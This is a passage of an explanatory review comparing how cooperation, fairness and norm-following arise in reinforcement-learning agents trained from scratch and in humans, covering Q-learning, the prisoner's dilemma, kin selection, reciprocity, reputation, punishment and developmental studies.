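# Cooperation, fairness and norm-following in agents trained by reinforcement learning from scratch, compared with humans

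## What is being asked, and the games used to study it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Since the 1990s, researchers have put such agents into games where they must give up some reward to help another player, to find out whether they learn to help.

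Humans often cooperate with strangers, split money fairly and follow rules that nobody enforces. The usual explanations are natural selection and learning from other people. An agent that starts from random settings and learns only from reward has neither of these influences. The question is which of these dispositions it develops, under what conditions, and whether they are values or just strategies that earn reward.

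There are decent reasons to expect either answer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, point out that natural selection and reinforcement learning can follow equations of the same form. Selection spreads strategies with higher payoffs through a population, while learning leads a single agent to choose actions with higher payoffs more often. So if selection could produce cooperators, perhaps learning can too. But under the same equations, both processes lead to mutual selfishness when nothing in the situation makes cooperation advantageous. A mechanism that works through reproduction or imitation may also fail for an individual learning from its own experience.

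Simulation results also conflict. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, conclude that cooperation, trust and fairness all emerge in simple learners that give weight to both past experience and future reward. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, work with neural networks in richer games and start from the opposite observation, that agents fail to cooperate there when each pursues its own reward. An online essay on AI risk, *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, argues that human kindness depended on accidents of human ancestry, which would make any other process unlikely to produce it.

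### The learning loop

At each step the agent receives an observation, for instance what the other player did last time. It chooses an action using its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions. The environment returns a reward and a new observation, and the learning algorithm then adjusts the policy. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes the aim as maximising *discounted* future reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the further away they are. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. With γ at 0.5 it counts for about 0.001, so the agent has almost no reason to give up reward now to gain another player's goodwill for later.

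Q-learning is the easiest version to follow. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each situation s and action a: its current estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow. After each action it corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random, so it keeps trying the alternatives.

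Suppose the agent's estimate for helping is 2, its immediate reward r for helping is −1, and the best estimate in the situation that follows is 4. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 4), or 2.06. The estimate rises despite the negative reward because helping led to a situation with a high estimate. The formula doesn't include the other player's reward, so if the agent learns to help, it does so because helping led to better situations for itself. When there are too many situations to list, as with images, a neural network replaces the table, but learning works in much the same way.

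Random initialisation fills the table or network with arbitrary numbers before the first step, using no human data or inherited behaviour. These starting numbers can still affect the results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on one simulated task, identical except for the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed by a statistically significant margin. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), in which agents learn together from scratch, also reports differences in the level of cooperation that come from initialisation.

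### One game in detail, two in brief

Two players each decide, at the same moment, whether to pay 1 so that the other receives 3. Researchers call this a donation game. If both pay, each ends up 2 ahead. If only one pays, that player loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither pays, nothing happens. Adding 1 to every payoff removes the negative number and gives the best-known game in the field, the prisoner's dilemma, in which paying goes by the name of cooperating and keeping one's money by the name of defecting:

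| Your payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in both columns. Against a cooperator it earns 4 instead of 3, and against a defector it earns 1 instead of 0. Tennant and colleagues call the first temptation greed and the second fear, and in this game they are equally strong. If both players defect because it earns more, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. They cannot avoid this in a single round, because neither player's choice can affect the other's.

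Yet learners can appear to escape mutual defection. Geng and colleagues analysed pairs of Q-learners that repeatedly play the single-round game without observing earlier rounds. Mutual defection is the only outcome in which each agent is making its best reply. But if the exploration rate ε stays below a threshold, about 42 percent for the pay-1-give-3 game, a pair that starts with high enough estimates for both actions settles into cooperating more often than not. The two agents start alike and so switch together. Whenever both lean towards defecting, both do badly, their estimates of defection fall, and they lean back towards cooperating. Neither defects against a cooperator often enough to learn how high the payoff is. Geng and colleagues treat this as an artefact of too little exploration, which seems right, because defection is still the better action and the agents have failed to learn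 that. Cooperation that develops from random settings can therefore be a learning failure, which cooperation rates alone would not reveal.

Things change properly when the same players meet repeatedly and can remember, because a partner can then respond to what happened last time.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Say four players hold 1 each and may put it into a pot, which the organiser doubles and shares out equally among all four. If everyone contributes, everyone finishes with 2. A player who holds back while the other three contribute finishes with 2.5. Each unit contributed returns only half a unit to its giver, so the selfish choice is to give nothing, and if all do that they finish with the 1 they started with. The same conflict arises whenever the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players. (People contribute about 38 percent of what they hold on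 average, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites.)

Researchers study fairness with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. People typically offer 40 to 50 percent, even though a responder who cares only about money should take any positive amount and a proposer who knows this should offer the minimum.

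### Three things "value" can mean

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, built a small simulated orchard with two agents. The tall one can pick fruit from trees and shrubs. The short one cannot reach the trees and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent might regularly pick yellow fruit and drop it where the short one can eat it.

That much is behaviour. An observer can count the fruit that changes hands without knowing anything about why it does.

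If the short agent does something useful in return, such as leaving the best shrubs alone, the tall agent may share because doing so increases its own reward. In that case, the sharing should fade if the short agent stops reciprocating and the tall agent keeps learning.

If the tall agent had a motive to share, it would keep handing over fruit when it got nothing in return, and would go some distance out of its way to do so. Mao and colleagues compare two charity volunteers, one sincere and one who goes home as soon as the date they hoped to impress has left. Even the sincere volunteer has limits, but a motive gives way slowly as helping takes more effort or sacrifice. Tests for separating values from strategies try to measure this.

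Persistence can mislead, however. An agent may keep sharing after training ends only because nothing updates its policy any more. Animal psychologists have the same problem with habits, which continue after the reward that built them has gone. An agent that ignores costs in everything it does will also look generous. Mao and colleagues could not rule this out in their agents, because they measured helping but no morally neutral behaviour to compare it with, so they drew no conclusion about the agents' moral character.

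The word "pays" is also ambiguous. Mao and colleagues wrote the tall agent's reward function so that the agent lost reward whenever it got ahead of the short one. Sharing therefore leaves it with less fruit but more reward. It is more useful to ask whether sharing pays in the environment's own score, here fruit eaten, because if "pays" meant "raises reward", no reinforcement learner could have a motive in the sense above. By that measure the tall agent might have such a motive, but its designers put it there, so this differs from finding a motive that developed under ordinary reward.

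### What "without selection pressures" rules out

Selection pressure means differences in survival, reproduction or being copied that make some traits spread. To exclude evolutionary pressure, an experiment has to leave out both inherited dispositions and the copying of success, the standard device in evolutionary models, where players adopt the strategy of whichever neighbour earns more. Excluding social pressure is harder. Agents must not be punished or rewarded by others for how they behave, choose partners by reputation, or learn from human examples. Very few experiments meet all these conditions, and even some whose agents start from random numbers do not.

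Some of these studies select and copy agents during training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced this method for tuning settings in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Many networks start from random weights and train side by side. Every so often, a copy of a better network replaces one that has fallen behind, and training continues with slightly altered settings. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) trained 50 agents this way on games about shared apples, scoring each policy by its own smoothed return and letting the networks pass down what they had learned. They were explicitly studying evolution. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) applies the same method to agents that learn to play together, where the role of selection is easier to overlook. An agent's final behaviour in such a study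 may result from selection among earlier networks as well as from its own experience.

The games often include a way to punish. Wang and colleagues gave every agent a beam to fire at others. Firing it reduces the agent's own reward by 1, and a hit reduces the target's by 50. The agents still have to learn when to use it, but the 50-to-1 ratio strongly suggests what kind of society might form. Other designs also give agents a motive to punish, so agents that learn to follow rules in them do so under sanctions. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), agents can earn reward by punishing a transgression. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) builds in a motivation to punish in line with the group.

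Researchers also influence the results by choosing which runs to report. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* criticizes papers that select the best few trials out of several. A milder form of this selection is routine. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) plotted results for the best group of settings they had tried, with five random seeds for each. That is a fair way to show what a method can do, but they measured the total reward of the whole group, so picking the best settings also meant picking the most cooperative agents.

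The choice of measure can change which agents look best. Mohamed and colleagues tuned several kinds of agent on Clean Up, a game in which someone has to clean a river, without reward, before apples will grow for anyone. Choosing designs by total apples favoured agents that could see one another's rewards, while choosing by Nash welfare, an average that drops towards zero if anybody is left with nothing, favoured agents that could not. In the final runs, the most productive groups gathered 1,530 apples but left at least one member with none. Another kind of agent shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally, but gathered about 12 percent fewer apples in total. Mohamed and colleagues retrained each chosen design on eight fresh seeds to deal with lucky runs, but somebody still had to decide what counted as best.

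The last source is human text, which a language model learns to predict before any reinforcement learning begins and which includes a great deal about sharing, cheating and fairness. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. Models trained only to predict text matched the human choices better than the same models did after the further training that turns them into assistants. Reinforcement learning on a language model therefore starts close to human conduct and may move away from it, the reverse of training that starts from random settings. Learning from human text also doesn't determine how cooperative a model will be. Across the 25 models that Affonso tested, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent.

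Suppose an experimenter avoids all four and puts two randomly initialised agents together for many rounds of the pay-1-give-3 game. Neither agent copies anyone, so inheritance is gone, but social incentives remain because each agent's reward depends on what the other does, and the other may come to act on what it has just seen. A partner that stops paying after you stop paying has imposed a sanction, even though the rules include no punishment. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes cooperation arising in a similar way. Its agents train by standard methods against a varied mix of partners and learn to adapt to each one during play. Adapting leaves each agent open to pressure from its partner, and this mutual pressure leads them to cooperate. To remove social incentives as well, the experimenter would need partners that never respond to anything,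 and against those, defecting earns 1 more in every round, as the table above shows.

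## How evolution and social learning are thought to have made humans cooperate

Natural selection should work against helping, just as reward does in a learner whose partner never responds. If the payoffs of the pay-1-give-3 game are counted in offspring instead of money, the animal that helps has one fewer and the animal it helps has three more, so the tendency to help should become rarer with each generation. Darwin already worried about sterile worker bees, which leave no offspring at all. Since 1964, biologists and anthropologists have proposed ways the benefit of helping could get back to the helper, or to the helper's genes or group.

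### Relatives

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, tracked copies of a gene rather than how the animal carrying it fares. Relatives may carry copies of the same gene inherited from a shared ancestor. The coefficient of relationship, r, is the expected fraction of a relative's genes that match for this reason. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and effectively 0 for strangers.

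Now take a gene that makes its carrier pay 1 so that a relative gains 3. The carrier's loss costs the gene 1 unit of reproduction. Of the relative's gain, a fraction r goes to copies of the same gene, which makes 3r. The remaining 3(1 − r) goes to genes in the proportions in which the population already has them, so it doesn't affect which genes spread. The helping gene therefore spreads if

3r − 1 > 0, or r > 1/3.

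Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors helping a relative when rb > c, where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. If helping costs 1 unit and gives the recipient 3, the rule favors helping a full sibling (r = 1/2, so rb = 1.5) but not a half-sibling (r = 1/4, so rb = 0.75). Hamilton's own example was an organism that would never die for one other individual but would do so to save more than two brothers, or more than eight first cousins.

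Biologists still argue about how far the rule extends, and Nowak et al. (2010) dispute the wider theory built on it. Smith (2020) writes in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* that the rule runs into trouble when the value of helping depends on what the partner does. In the pay-1-give-3 game it doesn't, so the derivation above holds. Smith also broadens r to mean how much more often helpers meet other helpers than they would by chance. This usually happens because helpers are related, but any way for helpers to find one another would have the same effect.

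Kin selection explains a lot about ants and parents. It doesn't explain why people help strangers, for whom r is close to zero.

### Partners who return the favour

*The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (Trivers, 1971) explained altruism without relying on relatedness. Suppose a drowning man has a 1-in-2 chance of dying if nobody helps, and a rescuer who jumps in runs a 1-in-20 risk that both of them drown. A single rescue brings the rescuer only risk. But if the two later swap places and the man returns the favour, each has exchanged a 1-in-2 chance of dying for about a 1-in-10 chance.

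Reciprocal help is vulnerable to cheats, such as a man who is saved from drowning but later won't save his rescuer. Trivers thought that natural selection had dealt with cheats through emotions: people like those who help them, feel more grateful when the help brings a larger benefit or takes a larger sacrifice, get angry at cheats, and feel guilty enough after cheating to make amends.

Some birds also keep track of which neighbours have helped them. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Krams and colleagues with 32 pairs of flycatchers. Each pair had one set of neighbours that had helped it against an owl and another that had not. When owls threatened both sets of neighbours, 30 pairs helped the past helpers, two stayed at their own nest, and none helped the neighbours that had not helped them.

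The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested reciprocity by inviting people to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner, tit for tat, was also the simplest entry. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the result and ran a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again.

Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, worked out when such a strategy can hold its own. Let w be the chance, after each round, that the same two players meet again. In the pay-1-give-3 game, two tit-for-tat players each gain 2 per round, which adds up to 2/(1 − w) on average. A player who always defects against tit for tat gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Defecting therefore does no better as long as

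2/(1 − w) ≥ 3, or w ≥ 1/3.

Alternating between defection and cooperation fails at the same threshold. The threshold is again one third because w and r both measure how reliably the benefit of helping comes back, and each must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. For a reinforcement learner, the discount factor γ has the same role as w.

This shows that reciprocity can last once it is common, but not how it starts. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 to each new partner and gets nothing back. Axelrod and Hamilton proposed that reciprocity could start in a small cluster of tit-for-tat players. If w is 0.9, two tit-for-tat players who meet can expect to gain 20 each, so they do better than the defectors even if only about 5 percent of their meetings are with each other.

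Reciprocity has more difficulty sustaining cooperation in larger groups. In a public goods game, a player who stops contributing because one member cheated also hurts everyone who did contribute, who may then stop too. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, cite models of this problem as a reason to doubt that reciprocity between self-interested individuals could support complex societies.

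### Reputation

People also help those they will never meet again if others are watching, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, this relies on the memory of the whole group, whereas direct reciprocity relies on an individual's memory of a partner.

Nowak and Sigmund modelled indirect reciprocity in 1998 with an image score, which goes up by one each time a player helps and down by one each time they refuse. Players help only those with a good score. Cooperation can survive if the chance of knowing a stranger's score is greater than the ratio of cost to benefit. In the game where a player pays 1 to give another player 3, that ratio is again one third.

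*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment that Wedekind and Milinski ran with eight groups of ten Swiss students. A donor could give up 2 francs so that a receiver got 4. Everyone played under a pseudonym, six times in each role, and the experimenters told them that they would not meet the same person with the roles reversed. Before deciding, donors saw what the receiver had done as a donor. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* reports that people gave more readily to those with a record of giving.

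However, Roberts (2015) points out in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* that under image scoring, a player who refuses to help a known cheat loses standing, even though helping the cheat would keep cheating profitable. In Roberts's simulations with random pairing, cooperation rose and collapsed in cycles. A community can avoid this only if it considers why someone refused to help, or lets people choose their partners.

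### Groups and culture

Darwin suggested that human tribes whose members made sacrifices for one another would defeat tribes whose members did not. The objection is that selfish members of a generous tribe do best of all. People also move and marry between tribes, so genetic differences between tribes fade before competition can have much evolutionary effect.

Richerson and colleagues argue that culture avoids this problem. Newcomers keep their genes but can adopt local customs, so groups can continue to behave differently even when they mix. Two processes might maintain these differences. One is conformist copying, in which people are disproportionately likely to do what most people around them do. If eight out of ten neighbours share their food, a conformist is more than 80 percent likely to share. The other is punishment. If a group punishes anyone who breaks a rule, and also anyone who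 fails to punish rule-breakers, people are better off following the rule, whatever it is. Different groups could settle on different rules, and those whose rules happened to benefit the group would grow, win wars, attract migrants or be imitated.

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested one prediction of this theory on 759 people from nine clans in four herding societies in Kenya. If norms of cooperation spread with culture, people should be more willing to cooperate with outsiders whose culture resembles their own, and the participants were. The result fits the theory but has another possible explanation, since groups that deal with each other a lot may come to adopt similar customs and trust each other.

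Critics have questioned the role of conformist copying. Smith finds little evidence of it in cooperation experiments. When players could see what others earned, they tended to copy the highest earners, and because those were the most selfish players, cooperation fell. *Why humans might help strangers* adds that in some mathematical models conformist copying makes it harder for helping to evolve. People also don't always follow their norms. Smith's example is the Mukogodo of Kenya, who say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters.

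Punishment is a stronger explanation, although *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions whether people punish those who fail to punish. It argues that modest punishment of free riders can sustain much cooperation within a group, so competition between groups isn't needed to explain it.

Early versions of cultural group selection theory explained why people would act against their own interests for the group. Smith quotes Boyd's later view that the theory predicts group-beneficial norms "maintained by self-interest", rather than altruism. On that view, people could follow a norm because it serves their interests rather than because they value it.

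### Why a trait spread and what moves the individual

None of these theories describes what a person is thinking when they help. Biologists distinguish the *ultimate* cause of a behaviour, the history of selection that made it common, from its *proximate* cause, whatever sets it off in the individual. Hamilton (1964) is careful to write, in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, that animals "will seem to value" their neighbours' fitness according to relatedness.

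Hamilton cites observations that a herring gull will accept a strange chick placed among its own for two or three days after hatching, but drives strangers away by the end of the first week, which is about when chicks begin to wander into other nests. Noddies, which nest in trees, never learn to recognise their young. Selection gave gulls a bias towards learning what their chicks look like at the age when that knowledge becomes useful, so they don't need to work out a coefficient of relationship.

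Human feelings can work in the same way. Sympathy may have spread because it helped people's relatives or attracted future partners. A person who feels it is relieved when someone else stops suffering, and that relief rewards helping immediately, even if no offspring or returned favour follows. On this view, selection shaped what people find rewarding, and people learn during their lives which actions bring those rewards. The agents that Wang and colleagues bred have a similar two-level design, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes bases an account of human social drives on this kind of design.

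A disposition to cooperate can help people pass on their genes and also be something they value. Upbringing alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce this disposition. Richerson and colleagues point to chimpanzees raised in human homes, which pick up many human behaviours but cannot live as full members of a human community.

### What people do in experiments

In the ultimatum game, responders give up real money to reject a low offer. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results and found that the average offer was 40 percent of the total and that responders rejected 16 percent of offers. Responders reject offers below 20 percent about half the time.

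A proposer who expects this has a selfish reason to be generous. The dictator game removes that reason, because the other player cannot reject the offer. *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (Engel, 2011) found that people still gave about 28 percent on average, though more than a third of them gave nothing. The averages for the two games come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that fear of rejection explains some of the generosity in the ultimatum game and leaves a good part unexplained.

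Most of those players were students. For *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, so whatever people inherit doesn't fix a fair share at 50 percent. The Machiguenga almost never rejected a low offer. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living required cooperation beyond the family, while an individual's wealth, age or sex predicted little.

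In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) studied punishment by having 240 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 units of money, and every unit contributed returned 0.4 to each member of the group. In half of the rounds, players could punish one another, paying 1 unit for every 3 taken from the target. The groups changed after every round and no two people met twice, so a punisher could never profit from the target's better behaviour later.

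Even so, about 84 percent of the players punished someone at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than average, and players said that free riders made them angry. In the last round with punishment, more than three quarters of the players contributed at least 15 of their 20 units, while in the last round without it, about three quarters contributed 5 or fewer.

When Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, players in some cities also punished people who had contributed more than they had themselves. Cooperation in those cities improved little or not at all.

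### How much is inborn

Very young children have had less time to learn, so they are an obvious group in which to look for an inborn tendency to help. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006), 24 toddlers aged 18 months saw an adult run into trouble, for example by dropping a clothes peg out of reach. Twenty-two of them helped at least once, usually within seconds and without being asked or thanked. They seldom picked up a peg that the adult had thrown down on purpose. In a later experiment by the same researchers, 20-month-olds who had received a toy each time they helped went on to help less than those who had received nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that helping is a habit built up by rewards.

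By 18 months, infants have had plenty of time to learn to help. In *Explicit Scaffolding Increases Simple Helping in Younger Infants*, Dahl and colleagues (2017) studied 69 infants, encouraging and praising only some of them for helping. Among infants younger than 15 months, those who were encouraged helped about twice as often as the others, and they kept helping more for several trials after the encouragement stopped. Older infants helped at the same rate with or without encouragement.

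For a while there seemed to be evidence from much earlier in life. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies a wooden figure struggling up a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies were then offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

The ManyBabies project, a network of infant laboratories, repeated the study on a much larger scale. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) report in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and could use the data from 567. In the version with a struggling climber, 49 percent chose the helper, as expected from guessing. The hill experiment is therefore no longer good evidence that babies are born favouring helpers,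 though some other test might still reveal a preference at that age.

Chudek and Henrich instead propose that humans evolved a "norm-psychology", a set of abilities for working out the local rules, remembering them, following them and enforcing them. On this view, children inherit a readiness to learn rules and get the rules themselves from their community. House, Silk and colleagues (2013) found roughly this pattern in *Ontogeny of Prosocial Behavior Across Diverse Societies*, which compared 326 children in six societies. When sharing meant giving something up, young children in all six societies shared less as they approached middle childhood. After that, children's behaviour diverged between societies as it moved towards that of local adults.

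Another view is that people are generous in one-off experiments out of habit. They spend their lives among family, colleagues and neighbours whom they will see again, and learn that cooperating with them brings benefits. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) reproduced this effect on a small scale in *Habits of Virtue*. Some participants first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each pairing was likely to continue, while others played games that usually ended after a round or two. In the one-off games that followed, participants from the longer pairings were more generous to strangers.

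In an evolutionary variant, the carry-over is genetic. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated agents that could never be certain whether they would meet a partner again, and selection favoured some generosity even towards partners who looked like strangers. In the pay-1-give-3 game with w at 0.9, cooperating throughout with a tit-for-tat partner earns 17 more than defecting throughout, while helping a partner one will never meet again loses only 1. Helping is therefore worthwhile if the chance of starting such a lasting relationship is above about 6 percent. A related account holds that kindness to strangers is a misfiring of instincts suited to tiny bands of relatives. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* gives Boyd's reply that many hunter-gatherers did not live in such bands and that large-scale cooperation with non-relatives has long been common.

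Some of what looks like generosity may also be confusion. Burton-Chellew and West (2013), in *Prosocial Preferences Do Not Explain Human Cooperation in Public-Goods Games*, had some people play without telling them that other players existed. These people put money into a "black box" and got some back, and they contributed about as much as people who knew they were in a group.

The carry-over view is hard to rule out for any single experiment, because no adult arrives without a history of repeated dealings.

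### What to look for in artificial agents

Four ingredients keep coming up in these accounts, and unlike a human upbringing, an agent's training can include some and leave out others.

Feelings that respond to others correspond to a term in the reward function for what happens to someone else. Repeated interaction matters only if an agent gives enough weight to future rewards. For example, in a game where each player can pay 1 to give the other 3, an agent with a discount factor γ below one third earns more by defecting against a tit-for-tat partner. Sanctions include fines and attacks, as well as losing a reputation or a partner. Teaching here means learning how to behave from others, whether by observation, from instruction or from their writing.

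An agent that starts from random settings and learns only from the environment's reward has no feelings for others and receives no teaching. If it cooperates, the likely causes are repeated interactions and sanctions, unless it has explored too little, like the Q-learners that Geng and colleagues analysed.

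## Simple learners in the prisoner's dilemma, from the 1990s

The economist John Cross proposed one of the simplest learning rules in 1973. The agent stores only a probability for each action. After acting, it receives a reward r between 0 and 1 and moves the probability of the action it took a fraction r of the way towards 1. The other probabilities shrink so that the total stays 1, and a reward of 0 leaves them all unchanged.

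Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* that when the learning steps are very small, a rule of this kind changes behaviour according to the replicator equation. This is the standard model of natural selection, in which a type's share of the population grows if it has more offspring than average.

The core of the proof, which Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, set out for any number of actions, takes only a few lines for two. Let x be the agent's probability of cooperating, u its average reward when it cooperates and v its average reward when it defects. With probability x it cooperates, and x then rises by (1 − x)u on average. With probability 1 − x it defects, and x falls by xv. The expected change is

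x(1 − x)u − (1 − x)xv = x · [u − (xu + (1 − x)v)]

The term in round brackets is the agent's average reward over both actions. So the probability of cooperating grows or shrinks depending on how far the reward for cooperating is above or below that average. If we read "probability" as "share of the population" and "reward" as "offspring", this is the replicator equation.

To apply the rule to the pay-1-give-3 game, we divide the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 by 4, which gives 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If both players cooperate half the time, cooperating earns 0.375 on average and defecting earns 0.625. The expected change in x is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.375 − 0.625), or −0.0625 per round.

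Individual rounds vary a lot around that average. Mutual cooperation raises x from 0.5 to 0.875, mutual defection lowers it to 0.375, and cooperating with a defector leaves it at 0.5. But defecting against a cooperator earns the full reward of 1 and takes x to 0, where it stays, because an agent that never cooperates can't be rewarded for cooperating. This is why the theorem requires small steps. Bloembergen and colleagues multiplied each step by 0.001, and their simulated learners closely followed the replicator equation to mutual defection. At that step size, a player of the pay-1-give-3 game would go from cooperating half the time to 1 percent of the time in about 18,000 rounds, whatever its partner did.

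Learning without memory therefore repeats what selection does in an unstructured population, where individuals meet at random and nothing brings the benefit of helping back to the helper. The equivalence also runs the other way. According to *From Pheromones to Policies* (2025), a population whose members copy successful neighbours behaves, taken as a whole, like a single Cross learner. And in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020), a whole population of Cross learners ends up defecting, since defection always earns more. Removing evolution from the experiment makes no difference to the outcome if the learner faces the same payoffs that selection would. (People seem to learn in both ways. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that imitation can explain about 62 percent of the strategic choices people make in experiments.)

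### What memory adds

In the Q-learning update from the opening section, an agent moves its estimate towards the immediate reward plus a future term, γ · max Q(s′, a′), which is its highest estimate for the next situation, discounted by γ.

An agent with no memory is always in the same situation, so it has only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The next situation s′ is the same whichever action it takes, so the future term is the same for both. Only the immediate reward differs, and defecting earns 1 more.

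An agent that remembers the last round can be in four situations, because each of the two players either cooperated or defected. It keeps one estimate for each move in each situation, which makes eight. Its move now helps determine the next situation. If the partner responds to that move, cooperating can lead to a situation with better prospects, and the future term can outweigh the payoff of 1 that the agent gives up by cooperating.

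Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Q-learners that differed in how many past rounds they took as input, how long they kept exploring, and whether they stored their estimates in a table or in a recurrent neural network, which can carry information forward from much earlier rounds. All of them learned to play optimally against tit for tat. In the pay-1-give-3 game with γ at 0.9, the optimal play is to cooperate every round, which earns a discounted reward of 30, compared with 21 for alternating between defection and cooperation and 13 for always defecting.

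So an agent can learn to cooperate from reward alone, with no relatives, population or human examples. But the reciprocity in this experiment came from tit for tat, which was fixed in advance.

When Sandholm and Crites paired Q-learners with each other, all of them had difficulty. Learners with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best. Neither player had a built-in inclination to cooperate, and each kept changing while the other was learning about it. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains that, in general, an agent can treat other players as part of its environment as long as they stay the same, but the guarantees behind single-agent learning fail once everyone is learning at once.

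### Win-stay, lose-shift

One way for two learners to sustain cooperation is a policy called win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov. The player repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 4 and switches if it earned 0 or 1:

| Last round | Your payoff | Your next move |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | Cooperate |
| You defected, the other cooperated | 4 | Defect |
| You cooperated, the other defected | 0 | Defect |
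| Both defected | 1 | Cooperate |

In other words, a Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects if they didn't.

Suppose two Pavlov players are cooperating and one of them defects once. It gets 4 instead of 3. Their moves differed, so both defect in the next round and each gets 1 instead of 3. Their moves then match again, and both go back to cooperating. The defector has gained 1 immediately and lost 2 a round later, so defecting brings no net gain as long as 2γ ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 1/2.

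Tit for tat deters a constant defector from γ = 1/3 upwards, whereas Pavlov needs a higher γ. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting from then on, getting 4 and 0 alternately. A learner with γ above 1/3 would do better to abandon tit for tat and forgive the first defection. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) lists the three policies that remain optimal by the learners' own estimates when both players use the same policy and remember one round: always defect, Pavlov, and grim trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects and then always defects.

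That Pavlov is stable doesn't mean that learners will find it. Bertrand and colleagues proved that they can, even if they start out always defecting. Their two players share a single table of estimates, an arrangement known as self-play. The process is easiest to follow without exploration. Take the pay-1-give-3 game with γ at 0.6, where endless mutual defection is worth 2.5 and endless mutual cooperation 7.5, and suppose the table starts with these estimates:

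| Last round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 4 | 5 |
| Both cooperated | 6 | 7 |

After a round of mutual defection, the players defect again because they value defecting at 5 and cooperating at 4. Each further round of mutual defection earns them only 1, so the value they place on defecting falls towards 2.5. Once it drops below 4, both players cooperate.

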